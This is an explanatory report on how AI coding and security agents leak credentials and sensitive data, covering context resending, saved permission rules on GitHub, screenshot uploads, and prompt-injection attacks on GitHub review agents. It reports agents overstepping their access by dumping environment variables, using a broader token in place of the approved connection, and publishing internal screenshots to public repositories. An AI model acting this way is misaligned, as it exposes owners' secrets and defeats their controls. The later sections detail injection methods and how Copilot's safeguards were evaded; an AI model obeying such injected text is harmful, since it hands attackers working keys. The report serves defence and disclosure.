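# Keeping credentials away from outside services when AI agents assess and repair code

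## What an AI security assessment reads, and where it sends it

A security assessment is a search for weaknesses in software and the systems that run it. Several companies now sell AI agents that do this work. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run commands and call services over many steps.

In a code review, an AI agent reads source code and looks for mistakes, such as a form that accepts input without checking it. In secret scanning, it looks for passwords and keys that developers have left in files. In a penetration test, it attacks a running system, with the owner's permission, to check whether a suspected weakness is real. The agent often writes the fix too. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, combines design review, code review and penetration testing in one service, AWS Security Agent. Most of its penetration tests finish within 16 hours,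 and it delivers code fixes along with the findings. The AI company Anthropic has a comparable tool that runs a team of agents. According to Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities*, the agents map a program's architecture, build a threat model (an account of who might attack it and how), look for flaws and check every finding before they write the report.

An AI agent that assesses code comes into contact with secrets. A secret is a value that gives access to whoever holds it, such as a password, a private key, or an API key, which a program uses to identify itself to another program. A secret used to log in is also called a credential. Developers put secrets in configuration files, and programs print them in logs and error messages. The agent reads all of these. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the company's coding agent can read every file in the directory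 where a user starts it and in the directories below, see the recent history of changes, and run any command the user could run. Even when a scan covers a single proposed change, agents read the whole repository for context, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security*.

### Supplied and discovered secrets

Supplied secrets are those that somebody gives the agent before the assessment starts. The agent needs a login to examine the pages behind one, and AWS's *Provide authentication credentials for penetration testing* describes several ways to supply it. The customer can type in a user name and password. The service can also fetch them from a vault (a store that holds secrets outside the agent and releases or uses them under set rules), get them from a small program that generates them, or take on a set of permissions that the customer has defined. AWS advises customers to use test accounts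 rather than personal or administrative ones.

That advice works because the owner chooses which secret to supply. The owner can give it few permissions and a short life, and cancel it on the day the test ends. The software around the agent also has the value in advance, so it can search for that exact string in everything it is about to send.

Nobody chooses a discovered secret, which the agent comes upon during the work. Ridge Security's *Your Pentest Agent Needs the Credential. Its LLM Doesn’t* (2026), a post from a vendor of such agents, gives a plain example. The customer supplies a test login, the agent signs in, and it asks the application for account details. The reply unexpectedly contains another user's email address and access token. That token carries whatever powers its owner had, and the software has to recognise it from its shape or its surroundings, because no one could have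 listed it beforehand. (The session cookie that the agent received at login sits awkwardly between the two kinds: nobody supplied it, but anyone could have predicted it.)

Belt writes in *Credential-Blind Agentic Pentesting* that most secrets in a penetration test are ones the agent discovers along the way, and that it often needs them again in later commands. Blanking them out therefore stops the test, so Belt and Ridge Security both replace them with placeholders, which trusted software exchanges for the real values. Ownership is another difficulty, because a key in a client's configuration file may belong to a supplier who never agreed to any assessment, and the client cannot consent on the supplier's behalf.

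### One database password, from file to report

The model usually runs on its provider's servers, while the software around it, called the harness, runs on the tester's machine. The harness carries out the actions the model requests and controls what goes back to the model. For example, Anthropic writes that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the harness and the model work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a text, called the context. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the context and sends the updated context back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer.

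Suppose a company has an agent review an internal web application, and a configuration file holds the password to the customer database. At step 3, the model requests that file. The harness reads it from disk, and the password is still on the company's machine. The harness then appends the file's text to the context, and request 4 carries it to the provider. Encryption in transit protects the password from eavesdroppers but not from the provider, because the model needs readable text. Unless the company runs the model itself or has accepted the provider for this kind of data, the password has now left the assessment environment (the machines, accounts and networks where the company has agreed its data may be handled). The provider may also keep the request in its logs, for a period that depends on the contract.

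At step 12 the agent checks whether the password opens the database. The model writes a command containing the password, and the harness runs it. Belt found that almost every tool prints the credential it uses, so the password appears again in the output. The context now holds three copies of the password, one each from the file, the command and the output.

If the database tool is an add-on, the password may also reach another party. Many add-ons connect to the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting outside tools, and an MCP server receives whatever the model puts into the call. Codex runs its own command tool in a sandbox that restricts file and network access, but Bolin notes that this sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

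Copies also accumulate on the local machine. Claude Code writes everything that passes through a tool to an unencrypted transcript, which it keeps for 30 days by default, and Anthropic warns that the operating system's file permissions are the only protection. Claude Code also saves a snapshot of each file before the agent edits it, so when the agent repairs a flaw by removing a password from a configuration file, the snapshot still contains the password.

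The last copy of a secret may be in the report, since the model drafts it from the context and can quote the offending line as evidence. Less obviously, a patch that removes a password also contains it, because a patch lists the lines it deletes. The password still works after the line is deleted, until someone rotates it by replacing it and switching off the old one.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) describe this copying as one stage in a chain of five. A secret enters the system (introduction), and the system copies it into context, history, logs, memory and generated code (propagation). Then an attack or an ordinary model error prompts its disclosure or misuse (trigger), the secret's privileges allow real damage (execution), and a long-lived secret keeps working outside the original session (persistence). Kenney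 and colleagues, who work for Corvic AI, which makes a vault product, argue that a system can remove the first two stages entirely by never letting the secret into the context. They concede that an agent holding no secret can still carry out a destructive operation it has permission for.

### How many requests carry the password

Codex sends the full history with every request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same default for the interface that programs use to call Claude. If an agent reads a file at step *k* of an *n*-step session, with one request per step, it sends the file's text in every request from *k* + 1 to *n*, or *n* − *k* times. For a file read at step 3 of a 40-step session, that is 37 times. The agent also sends the command at step 12 and its output in each of the 28 requests after that step, so the provider receives 37 + 28 + 28 = 93 copies of one password.

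The volume of text grows the same way. If each of 40 steps adds an equal portion and resends the earlier ones, the session sends 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 portions, compared with 40 if each were sent once.

Request 4 already discloses the password, and the other 36 requests go to the same company under the same terms, so the password is not 37 times as exposed. The other requests still matter because each may leave its own log entry, and because deleting the file from disk after step 3 does not remove the password from them.

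With caching, the provider reuses the computation it has already done on the opening part of the text. This saves money and time, but the Codex harness still sends everything, so the password is sent just as many times. Caching also creates a small incentive to leave the password where it is. Bolin explains that the saving depends on an exact match with the earlier text, so if a harness erased the password from step 3, the provider would have to process everything after that point again.

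If the provider stored the conversation, the file would cross the network only once. Anthropic is testing this with message threads, in which each request after the first contains only what is new. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. OpenAI has an option with a similar effect, but Codex did not use it as of January 2026, partly because storing the conversation conflicts with contracts under which OpenAI keeps no customer data.

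Trimming makes the total harder to calculate. When the context nears the model's limit, the harness compacts it by replacing the older history with a summary. If this happens once, after step 20, the file's text has already been sent in 17 requests (4 to 20), and it is sent once more in the request for the summary. If the summary omits the password, the total stays at 18, assuming the step-12 copies disappear too. If the summary includes it, the remaining 20 requests also carry it and the total is 38, one more than without trimming. Claude Code's summaries keep "key code snippets", which could easily include a line of configuration. In Codex, the compacted history includes an encrypted item that only OpenAI's servers can read, so the customer cannot search it for the password.

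Resuming a session restores the files the agent had read, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, so the next request sends any password in them to the provider again. Subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of a task, have their own contexts. A password that a subagent reads enters the main agent's context only if the subagent's closing summary quotes it, but the subagent's own requests have already sent it to the provider.

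### Who can receive it

A recipient is authorised if the secret's owner agreed beforehand that this party may receive this kind of value for this purpose. An agreement that covers source code does not necessarily cover a production password in that code.

| Recipient | How the password could get there | When the recipient is authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | In the context, with each request after the file read | The owner's agreement covers secrets as well as code |
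| Add-on tool or its server | As part of a tool call | The owner has approved this tool and its operator, separately from the provider |
| Scanner | It reads the same files in search of secrets | It runs inside the assessment environment, or the owner has agreed to an outside one |
| The secret's issuer | In a login or a test of whether the secret works | The test is within the agreed scope; the issuer often knows the value already |
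| Code platform, such as GitHub | In a patch, a comment or a bug report | Everyone who can read the repository may know the secret |
| The public | Through a public repository or log | Never, while the secret works |

For the database password, the issuer is the company itself. For a cloud key it would be the cloud company.

Belt treats the model provider as the adversary, even though the provider is the legitimate recipient of the data, and counts the provider's logs, subcontractors and a possible breach among the dangers. Many organisations will not need to be this strict, since a company that already keeps its database and passwords with a cloud host has accepted a similar risk. Such a company does still need to know who the model provider is. Anthropic's *Data usage* states that requests made through Microsoft's Foundry service go to Anthropic's infrastructure, and AWS may process its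 agent's prompts outside the region where the customer's data is stored.

One recipient can also receive the same secret by two routes with different terms. When a Claude Code user sends a feedback report, Anthropic receives the full conversation, and the same command can open an issue in a public GitHub repository. If a user agrees to share a transcript after a satisfaction survey, the software removes text that matches known patterns for API keys and tokens, then uploads the rest. An ordinary database password would probably be uploaded because it matches no such pattern.

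### Prompt injection

So far the password has moved through normal operation, but an attacker can also steer it through prompt injection, by planting text that the agent will read and treat as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview. This works because a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between the operator's instructions and the applicant's data. David C thinks the weakness may never be fully fixed, and recommends fixed limits, outside the model, on what the system can do. He also passes on a rule of thumb from an online discussion that while a model processes information from some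 party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This rule is hard to follow in a security assessment, because the agent holds working credentials while it reads code, web pages and error messages that strangers may have written.

### Four questions to ask of a leak

A leak through a planted instruction needs a different remedy from a leak through an ordinary log file, even if both expose the same password. Four questions distinguish the two kinds of leak.

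1. Which secret was it: supplied or discovered, what did it open, and did it still work?
2. Which recipient got it, and had the owner authorised that recipient?
3. Which route did it take: the context, a tool call, a transcript, a published comment?
4. Which control stopped it, or would have?

The agent discovered the database password and sent it to the model provider, the first outside recipient, in the context of request 4. A rule denying the agent access to credential files, which Anthropic suggests for Claude Code, could have kept the password out of that request, but it would also have kept the agent from finding a flaw that the company had asked it to look for.

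## Passwords and screenshots disclosed with no attacker involved

### One token needed, a whole file sent

A quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed code changes. The assistant needed only one secret, an access token for the code-hosting platform GitLab. The project's instructions pointed it to a configuration file that held the token along with production passwords, a token for the company's human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the entire file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an outside AI service.

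The security company NordLayer disclosed the case in November 2026. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, when the assistant came to a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it kept looking and read out every environment variable on the computer, exposing more passwords and tokens. (Environment variables are named values that the operating system passes to programs, and developers often keep passwords in them.) Afterwards the assistant wrote, "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output… I'd rotate them."

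The GitLab token was a supplied secret. The others were in the same file, but nobody had decided to supply them, so in practice the assistant discovered them. They leaked because the assistant read the whole file when the task needed only one line. Ten also probably undercounts the disclosures, because if this assistant resends its history as Codex does, it sent the passwords again with every later request in a session.

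Vakaris Noreika, a cybersecurity expert at NordLayer, attributes the repetition to agents not remembering rules from one session to the next. That is true of many agents, but it explains only part of this case. The project's instruction to fetch the token from that file, which a person had written, did persist between sessions. Even an assistant with perfect memory would have followed that instruction on the tenth day unless somebody had noticed the problem on the first day.

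NordLayer describes a second, similar incident. An employee wanted pages from Confluence, a documentation platform, but the assistant's approved MCP connection did not give access to them. The employee asked whether a new API token would work instead, and the assistant confirmed that it did. In both incidents, the usual method failed and the assistant used one with broader access, the second time at a person's suggestion. NordLayer advises giving agents an approved way to reach what they need, and keeping valuable passwords in a vault, separate from everyday project credentials.

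NordLayer sells AI Scout, the monitoring product that recorded these sessions. TechRadar does not name the employer or the assistant, and it mentions no outside check. It also does not say what the employer had agreed with the AI service, so it is unclear whether the service was authorised to receive the data.

The behaviour is easy to reproduce, though. The developer Kevin Roleke put a small program between two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, and the companies that run their models, and logged every outgoing message. He planted realistic secrets in six software projects and asked the agents to look around the code and help set it up. Both agents sent at least one secret from every project on every run. Roleke concedes that asking for help with configuration practically invites an agent to open configuration files, but such requests are normal.

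A check on the developer's machine might have stopped part of the NordLayer leak. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret scanning, offers a tool called ggshield. According to Help Net Security's *Product showcase* (2026), it scans files before the assistant reads them and blocks the read if it finds a secret. It also scans command output, but only after the command has run, so it can only notify the user. A check like this would probably have blocked the 10 file reads, provided it recognised the passwords. It would probably not have blocked the last step, a command that lists all environment variables, because the secrets appear only in the output. Blocking the file would also have cut the assistant off from the GitLab token, and the review would have stalled until someone moved the token elsewhere.

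### How an approved command keeps its password

NordLayer's assistant sent passwords to one company. Apiiro, a firm that sells application security software, found a way in which they reach the public.

Claude Code asks before it runs most commands. If a developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves a rule that lets it skip the question in future sessions. According to Anthropic's documentation, it saves the rule in settings.local.json, inside a hidden folder of the project. A rule can allow every command that begins the same way, which is what the prompt offers for a command that runs a project's tests. It can also allow only one exact command, and then the file has to contain the command's full text so that Claude Code can compare later commands with it. If the text includes a password, the password is stored unencrypted in the file. The command that tried out the database password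 at step 12 of the earlier example would be saved there if the tester approved it permanently.

The file is meant to stay on the developer's machine, so Claude Code adds it to a list of files that Git, the usual system for tracking changes to code, should ignore. Apiiro explains in Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* that this list belongs to one machine, so it does not cover a copy of the project on another machine, a folder that later becomes a repository, or a file that someone has already committed (saved into the project's history).

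Apiiro searched public GitHub at the start of November 2026 and found 104,185 copies of the file in 103,617 repositories. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that 1,122 of the copies, about 1.1%, held at least one secret, with 1,379 different secrets in total. More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database. Others included 43 logins for public servers, some with full administrator rights, and 23 AWS keys. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations had also exposed files. One had published the owner password for a medical-records app's database, and a database vendor had published a key for managing its own cloud account.

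Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories when it widened the search to include older versions of the file, settings files that teams share on purpose, and saved conversations with agents. Menow's *Claude Code* rightly warns against adding this figure to the smaller total, since the wider search includes the narrower one.

Pattern-based scanners catch only some of these secrets. They look for a format, such as the prefix a company puts on all its keys or a long random string, but a password that somebody made up and typed into a command looks like any other word. Apiiro ran two popular scanners over the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and neither flagged 215, so both flagged only 300 of the same files. A team that uses only one of these scanners therefore misses many secrets that the other would have found.

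The figure of 215 should be treated with some caution because Apiiro never tested the credentials. It judged them by their format and surroundings, and some of the passwords may be dummies or may have stopped working long ago, in which case a scanner was correct not to flag them. One organisation that Apiiro warned confirmed that its key had worked.

GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* recommends a rule on GitLab's servers that rejects any upload adding that file. The rule checks only the filename, so it does not need to recognize credentials in the contents. It does not stop changes to a copy already in the repository, so a team has to remove existing copies first.

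### Who put the files there

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied to Apiiro's findings in a post on the forum Hacker News. He wrote that Claude Code had never removed secrets from what it saves, and that the team was looking at ways to prevent the problem. He also argued that people must have created the exposed copies by hand and checked them in, because Claude Code configures Git to ignore the file when creating it.

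Two findings count against that. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories whose history Apiiro traced, the commit that changed the file listed Claude as a co-author. The label does not show whether the developer asked for that file or just told the agent to commit everything, but the agent took part. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian looked at about 3,000 appearances of leaked secrets and found every one in a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes. People may well have committed many of the files, but it is hard to believe that they wrote the rules by hand.

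Cherny recommended using auto mode, in which Claude Code asks for fewer approvals, instead of lists of permissions. When a reader objected that auto mode could save the same commands, he replied, "Yeah good catch". Users had been reporting the problem since August 2025.

A developer at ironPeak, a security consultancy, says he glanced at each command for half a second before allowing it, and only later noticed that he had committed the file with his own secrets in it. UpGuard analysed 18,470 of these files from public repositories to learn which permissions developers grant, and assumed that they contained no credentials. If Apiiro's rate of 1.1% held for that collection, about 200 of the files contained at least one.

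Several firms have now counted the secrets in these files, each in a different way.

| Who counted | What they searched | What they found | Did the secrets work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apiiro, narrow search | Copies of the file on public GitHub in early November 2026 | 1,379 secrets in 1,122 files | Apiiro did not test them; one owner confirmed a working key |
| Apiiro, wider search | The same, plus older versions, shared settings and saved conversations | 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories | As above |
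| GitGuardian | Everything uploaded to public GitHub from January 2025 to 7 November 2026 | 31,088 secrets in 23,276 repositories | 5,343 worked when GitGuardian detected them |
| Lakera | About 46,500 packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code | 33 files with credentials, in 30 packages | Lakera counted only live ones |

GitGuardian's total is far larger than Apiiro's partly because it includes files that people have since taken down. The share that worked, about 17%, is the best available hint of how many leaked values a stranger could have used on the day they appeared. GitGuardian also found that the monthly number fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October. It does not know why and says Anthropic would have to explain the drop.

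TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that Lakera, whose count came first, found the settings file in 428 packages. Roughly one file in 13 exposed a live credential, about seven times Apiiro's rate. The two firms searched different places and counted differently, so the gap need not mean that package authors are more careless. All of these companies sell security products, and none of them has checked another's list of secrets. The evidence for how the leak happens is much stronger, since Anthropic's own documentation describes how the rules are saved and GitLab describes the same behaviour.

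Apiiro advises approving patterns instead of exact commands, and having commands refer to an environment variable instead of containing the password. This keeps the password out of the settings file, but it would not have helped the company in the NordLayer case, where the assistant read out all the environment variables. Preventing that would require keeping the password in a vault until the moment of use and ensuring that the program that receives it does not print it.

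Some developers deliberately write secrets into the instruction files they give their agents. Radware, another security vendor, searched public repositories for these files and reports in *The New .env* that it found keys for AI services and payment companies, as well as production database passwords. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential this way, the credential did not appear in the project's other documentation. Developers apparently include secrets in instructions to an agent that they would leave out of documentation for colleagues, even though both are in the same public repository.

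### Screenshots for the reviewer

When an agent changes how a page looks, reviewers want screenshots from before and after. Glow Security, which sells protection for laptops and other work devices, traced what agents did with these screenshots and found more than 13,000 of them, from 343 organisations, in over 900 public repositories. It named its findings PixelLeak.

The developers' code was in private repositories. A person can attach a picture to a GitHub pull request (a proposed change that others review) through the website, but agents mostly work from the command line, which has no such function for private repositories. If an agent put the picture in the private repository and linked to it, the reviewer would see a broken image, because GitHub fetches linked images without logging in. So the agents put the pictures in a public repository and linked to them.

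TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* includes one agent's record of its reasoning. The agent had to let reviewers see the images while keeping everything except a single web page out of the repository. It concluded that only outside hosting would satisfy both requirements, so it created a new public repository for two screenshots. Its reasoning was correct given those requirements, but it omitted a third that a human colleague would probably have taken for granted, that nobody outside the company should see the pictures.

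At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent was checking a fix to an internal billing screen. As proof, it uploaded images showing a utility company's billing records to a public repository in the developer's personal account. The security team had no reason to look there, because the agent ran on the developer's laptop and the images were outside the company's GitHub organisation. The images were still online when Glow got in touch.

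According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations*, 93% of the leaks involved repositories under a developer's own username, so a company that searched only its own account would have missed these leaks. In about a third of the organisations, developers used gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. It marks them with a fixed tag, so anyone who knows the tag can search for them.

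At one company, agents wrote the workaround into a skill, a package of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, and many agents eventually used it for every piece of work. The screenshots revealed features months before release. Unlike one person's unwise shortcut, this one spread to every agent that loaded the skill, and the developers who benefited had little reason to check where the images came from.

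Most of what Glow describes, such as billing records and unreleased designs, is not secret as defined so far, because it does not give access to anything. A search for passwords and keys in text would therefore not flag these uploads. It would be better to stop agents from creating public repositories without a person's approval, or to give them private image storage that reviewers can open. Glow recommends reviewing employees' personal accounts and reading the instructions in any skill before agents use it.

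Anyone could inspect the public repositories, and Glow notified every organisation it could identify. But neither TechRadar nor Tom's Hardware reports that anyone else has repeated the count, and Glow sells the kind of control over developers' agents that it recommends.

### Eight of nine planted credentials

GitGuardian has tested how readily an agent built for security work, rather than for coding and repair, comes across secrets. It used ARTEX, an open-source penetration-testing framework. Attackers adopted ARTEX within weeks of its release in July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

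*AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, a sponsored Help Net Security article by GitGuardian's staff, describes a test in which they planted nine credentials in a simulated GitHub repository. Some were in configuration files, and others were in the change history or on side branches (parallel versions of the code). The researchers used a version of ARTEX without a secret scanner, so the agent had only general tools such as Git and text search. Some prompts told the agent to look for exposed secrets, while others only asked it to assess the repository's security.

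In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine planted secrets. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt never mentioned credentials. The agent recovered one secret, an AWS key, from the commit history after the next commit had removed it. The model refused to use the credentials it found, so the test covers only discovery.

The phrase "where the agent investigated" excludes the runs in which it did not, and the article does not say how many runs were in either group. The test also used a single repository, which GitGuardian had designed, with secrets in places where its own products look. The test therefore does not support a general success rate of eight in nine. The result about the prompts is more useful and needs fewer runs to be convincing. An owner cannot keep an assessment agent away from secrets by not mentioning them in the instructions,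 because an agent checking whether a repository is secure will look for passwords, as any competent human tester would.

### The yearly count, and Claude Code's share of it

GitGuardian also counts the new secrets exposed on public GitHub each year. It found 28,649,024 in 2025, 34% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*. Even if all 31,088 credentials from the settings files had appeared in 2025, they would make up only about 0.1% of that total.

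GitGuardian found secrets in about 3.2% of the commits that Claude Code helped write, roughly double the 1.5% for all public commits. For several reasons, this difference does not show that Claude Code makes a developer twice as likely to leak a password.

The two groups of commits contain different work. People use coding agents to start projects quickly and connect them to outside services, which requires keys, while someone correcting a spelling mistake in a manual is unlikely to leak one. A rate per commit also doesn't adjust for size, and a commit with a thousand new lines has more room for a password than one with three. Finally, GitGuardian can recognise Claude Code's help only where a label in the commit records it, so work by other assistants, or by Claude Code with that label switched off, counts towards the general rate.

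SC Media reports that the rates for Claude Code and for human developers began to converge around September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The yearly average doesn't show this change. A better model might explain it, and so might a change in who was using the tool.

GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool for the gap, because developers still decide what they publish. A fair test would give the same tasks to similar developers, with and without the agent, and compare what they publish. Until someone does that, the doubled rate is only weak evidence that the same developer would have been safer without Claude Code, though it is a good reason to scan commits made with it before publishing them. The counts come from GitGuardian's own detection software, and the press coverage repeats them without an independent recount.

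### What rotation repairs

Rotation has an advantage over deletion because nobody has to find the copies. GitGuardian found one token for the web company Cloudflare in 559 versions of a software image on Docker Hub, a site where people distribute packaged programs. Deleting the original file would have left all 559 copies in place, whereas disabling the old token makes every copy useless at once, including any in a provider's logs or on the laptop of someone who downloaded the image.

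Many owners never revoke their leaked secrets. When GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

Exposed credentials need to be replaced quickly because attackers search for them too. In a case that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, an attacker's agent running ARTEX searched GitHub for secrets, found one that worked and was taking data from a cloud vault five minutes after it started. Thomas notes in *Cinq minutes pour voler des données* that this is one documented case and depended on a credential that was both exposed and still valid. He also repeats GitHub's advice to replace an exposed credential immediately.

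Before rotating a secret, the owner needs to know which programs use it, or those programs will stop working. GitGuardian advises checking the sign-in and access logs afterwards for new keys, accounts and permissions. An intruder who used the old password to create an account still has that account after the password changes.

Rotation also fails if the new secret is stored in the same place as the old one. If the company in the NordLayer case had replaced its passwords after the first session but put the new ones in the same file, the second session would have sent those too. The same problem can occur with saved commands. Once the password changes, the old rule no longer matches the new command, so Claude Code asks for permission again, and a developer who gives the same answer saves the new password too. Apiiro advises rotating first and cleaning up afterwards, which is right for a key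 that is already public, but the replacement should be stored somewhere else from the start.

Sometimes the organisation that leaked a secret cannot rotate it. If the leaked key belongs to a supplier, only the supplier or the key's issuer can replace it, so the organisation has to admit the leak and ask them to do so.

Rotating credentials does not help when the exposed information is sensitive in itself. CybelAngel's *How an AI Tool Pushed Client Strategy Notes to GitHub [Analyst Commentary]* describes a consultancy-style collection of client strategy notes that appeared on GitHub after someone had worked on them with Claude Code. CybelAngel, a security firm, could not establish whether the agent or the user had published them. Either way, a client's strategy cannot be cancelled and reissued like a key. Similarly, the manufacturer with the billing screenshots could take the images down and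 tell the utility company, but it could not take back what anyone had already seen.

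## GitHub review agents that published their own keys

Many projects on GitHub automatically start an agent when somebody writes to them, and a stranger can write text that tricks the agent into revealing its keys. The agents that saved passwords in settings files or put screenshots in public repositories did so without being tricked.

### How a workflow starts an agent and gives it keys

GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for running routine jobs, such as testing each proposed change. A project's maintainers describe the jobs in a file called a workflow, which also lists the events that start them, such as somebody opening a pull request or commenting on an issue (a bug report or request). GitHub runs the jobs on a runner, which is usually a temporary virtual machine. According to Microsoft (2026), the runner may receive the repository's contents, a GitHub token, cloud credentials, tokens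 for publishing packages and keys for outside services, depending on the workflow.

Maintainers can add an AI agent to a workflow as an action, a ready-made component that someone else has published. They store an API key for the model with GitHub, and the workflow passes it to the agent, typically as an environment variable. The action then builds a prompt from the pull request's title, description, comments and changed code. The harness runs the model's tool calls on the same machine that holds the keys, and the action posts the findings as a comment. In a public repository, anyone with a GitHub account can write text that goes into the prompt, and the posted comment is public.

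Two defaults reduce the danger. First, GitHub withholds a repository's secrets when a pull request comes from a fork (somebody else's copy of the repository), although maintainers can choose a trigger that supplies them. Second, Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* explains that Anthropic's Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex action start only for users and bots with write access to the repository, and that both have settings to relax this restriction. A project that wants an agent to sort bug reports from the public has to relax it, since the public has no write access.

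Wiz, a cloud security company, found Claude Code Action in use in over 12,000 public workflows and Google's Gemini CLI action in over 1,000. Many of these workflows probably keep the default settings, but the defaults have failed too. GMO Flatt Security found that one mode of Claude Code Action did not check whether a human account had started it, so an attacker could get past the access check and give the agent untrusted text.

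### Comment and Control

The security researcher Aonan Guan reported the first of three such leaks to Anthropic in October 2025. It affected Claude Code Security Review, an action that looks for vulnerabilities in pull requests. He then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to try the same approach on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. The post *Comment And Control* (Guan, 2026) describes the results.

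| Agent | What the attacker wrote | Secrets exposed | Where they appeared | Vendor's fix | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | An Anthropic API key and a GitHub token | A comment on the pull request, and the workflow's log | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | The title of an issue and comments on it | A Gemini API key | A public comment on the issue | Guan describes none | $1,337 |
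| GitHub Copilot agent | Hidden text in an issue | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | A file in a pull request | None at the time; GitHub said it was exploring further restrictions | $500 |

The maintainers had supplied all of these secrets so that the agents could work. The models had no use for them. The harness needs the API key to call the model, but the model can review code without seeing the key. Because the key was on the machine where the model's commands ran, a command could find it.

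In the first case, the action copied the pull request's title straight into the prompt. Guan wrote a title instructing the model to run commands and return the output as a security finding, which the action then published. With Gemini, the researchers added text, disguised as a trusted part of the prompt, saying that sharing keys was safe. Both attacks could start without the victim doing anything, because the workflow runs as soon as someone opens a pull request or files an issue.

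The Copilot agent needed a person to assign it the issue. Guan put his instructions in a part of the issue that the agent reads but GitHub's website does not display, so the maintainer would see an ordinary request and assign it to the agent.

### Why the attacker needed no server

An attacker who finds a secret on someone else's machine usually has to send it to their own server. A firewall can block that connection, and the attempt may alert the owner. Guan didn't need such a connection because the agents publish on GitHub as part of their normal work, so he could read the key on the pull request page.

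According to Guan, an attacker can also collect a key from the logs, which ordinary users rarely look at, without leaving anything in the conversation. If the agent posts the key in a comment instead, the attacker could afterwards change the pull request's title back to something harmless, close the pull request and delete the comment, as Lyons (2026) notes in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, an article for The Register. A maintainer who missed the comment would then have little reason to rotate the key.

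GitHub had protected its Copilot agent against this kind of theft with three measures, and Guan got past all of them. The first removed secrets from the environment of the process that ran the agent's commands. Other processes on the same machine still had the secrets, and a command could inspect those processes. The second scanned each change for secrets before the agent uploaded it, but it looked for the known prefixes of GitHub tokens, so Guan had the agent store the tokens in an altered form. The third was a firewall that let the agent contact only approved addresses, which had to include GitHub because the agent delivers its work there.

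Because these were supplied secrets, GitHub's scanner could also have searched for their exact values. That search would still have missed the altered copy unless the scanner also tried the alteration Guan chose, and an attacker who controls the agent can choose a different one.

### A security reviewer for trusted code

Anthropic rated the flaw in its action as critical, at 9.4 out of 10 on the industry's severity scale. It also told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection." The documentation now says that the action "should only be used to review trusted PRs" and recommends a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer to approve each outside contributor's workflow before it runs.

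For some customers this is a reasonable limit. In a company's private repository, every pull request comes from a colleague, and the reviewer's task is to find honest mistakes. An employee who wanted to steal the key might have easier ways to get it. A vendor may also sell a tool for trusted input only, as long as customers know about this limit when they install it.

But the limit fits badly with what people expect of a security reviewer, because the changes that open-source maintainers most want checked for deliberate harm are those from strangers. Under Anthropic's advice, a maintainer has to decide that a pull request is trustworthy before asking the agent whether it is safe. Approval would probably have stopped Guan's attack, because his title was visible and looked nothing like a normal title. It would work less well against instructions that are hidden on the page or buried in a long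 code change. A maintainer who read closely enough to find those would already have done much of the agent's work.

GitHub first closed the Copilot report as a known issue that posed no significant security risk, and said it could not reproduce the attack. Guan replied with the agent's filtering code, which showed that GitHub had built the software to prevent this kind of exposure. GitHub then reopened the report and paid him in March 2026, but still called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation."

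### The missing advisories

When a company fixes a security flaw, it usually publishes an advisory and obtains a CVE, a number in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Security tools use these numbers to warn people who run an affected version. Lyons reports that Anthropic, Google and GitHub published no advisories and obtained no CVEs for Guan's findings, and that none of them answered The Register's questions.

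Guan told Lyons that he knew some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version. A pinned workflow keeps using one version until somebody changes it. Careful teams pin versions so that a tampered update can't reach them automatically, but this also keeps out unannounced fixes. Without an advisory, these teams may never learn that they need to update.

The vendors did not publicly explain their reasons. They may have seen prompt injection as a general weakness of language models, with no single faulty version to list. That would be a fair point for GitHub, which described a limit of its whole design, but not for Anthropic, which had changed its action's code and so had versions with and without the change. A warning in the documentation reaches people who are about to install the action, but those who installed it a year ago have no reason to read the page again.

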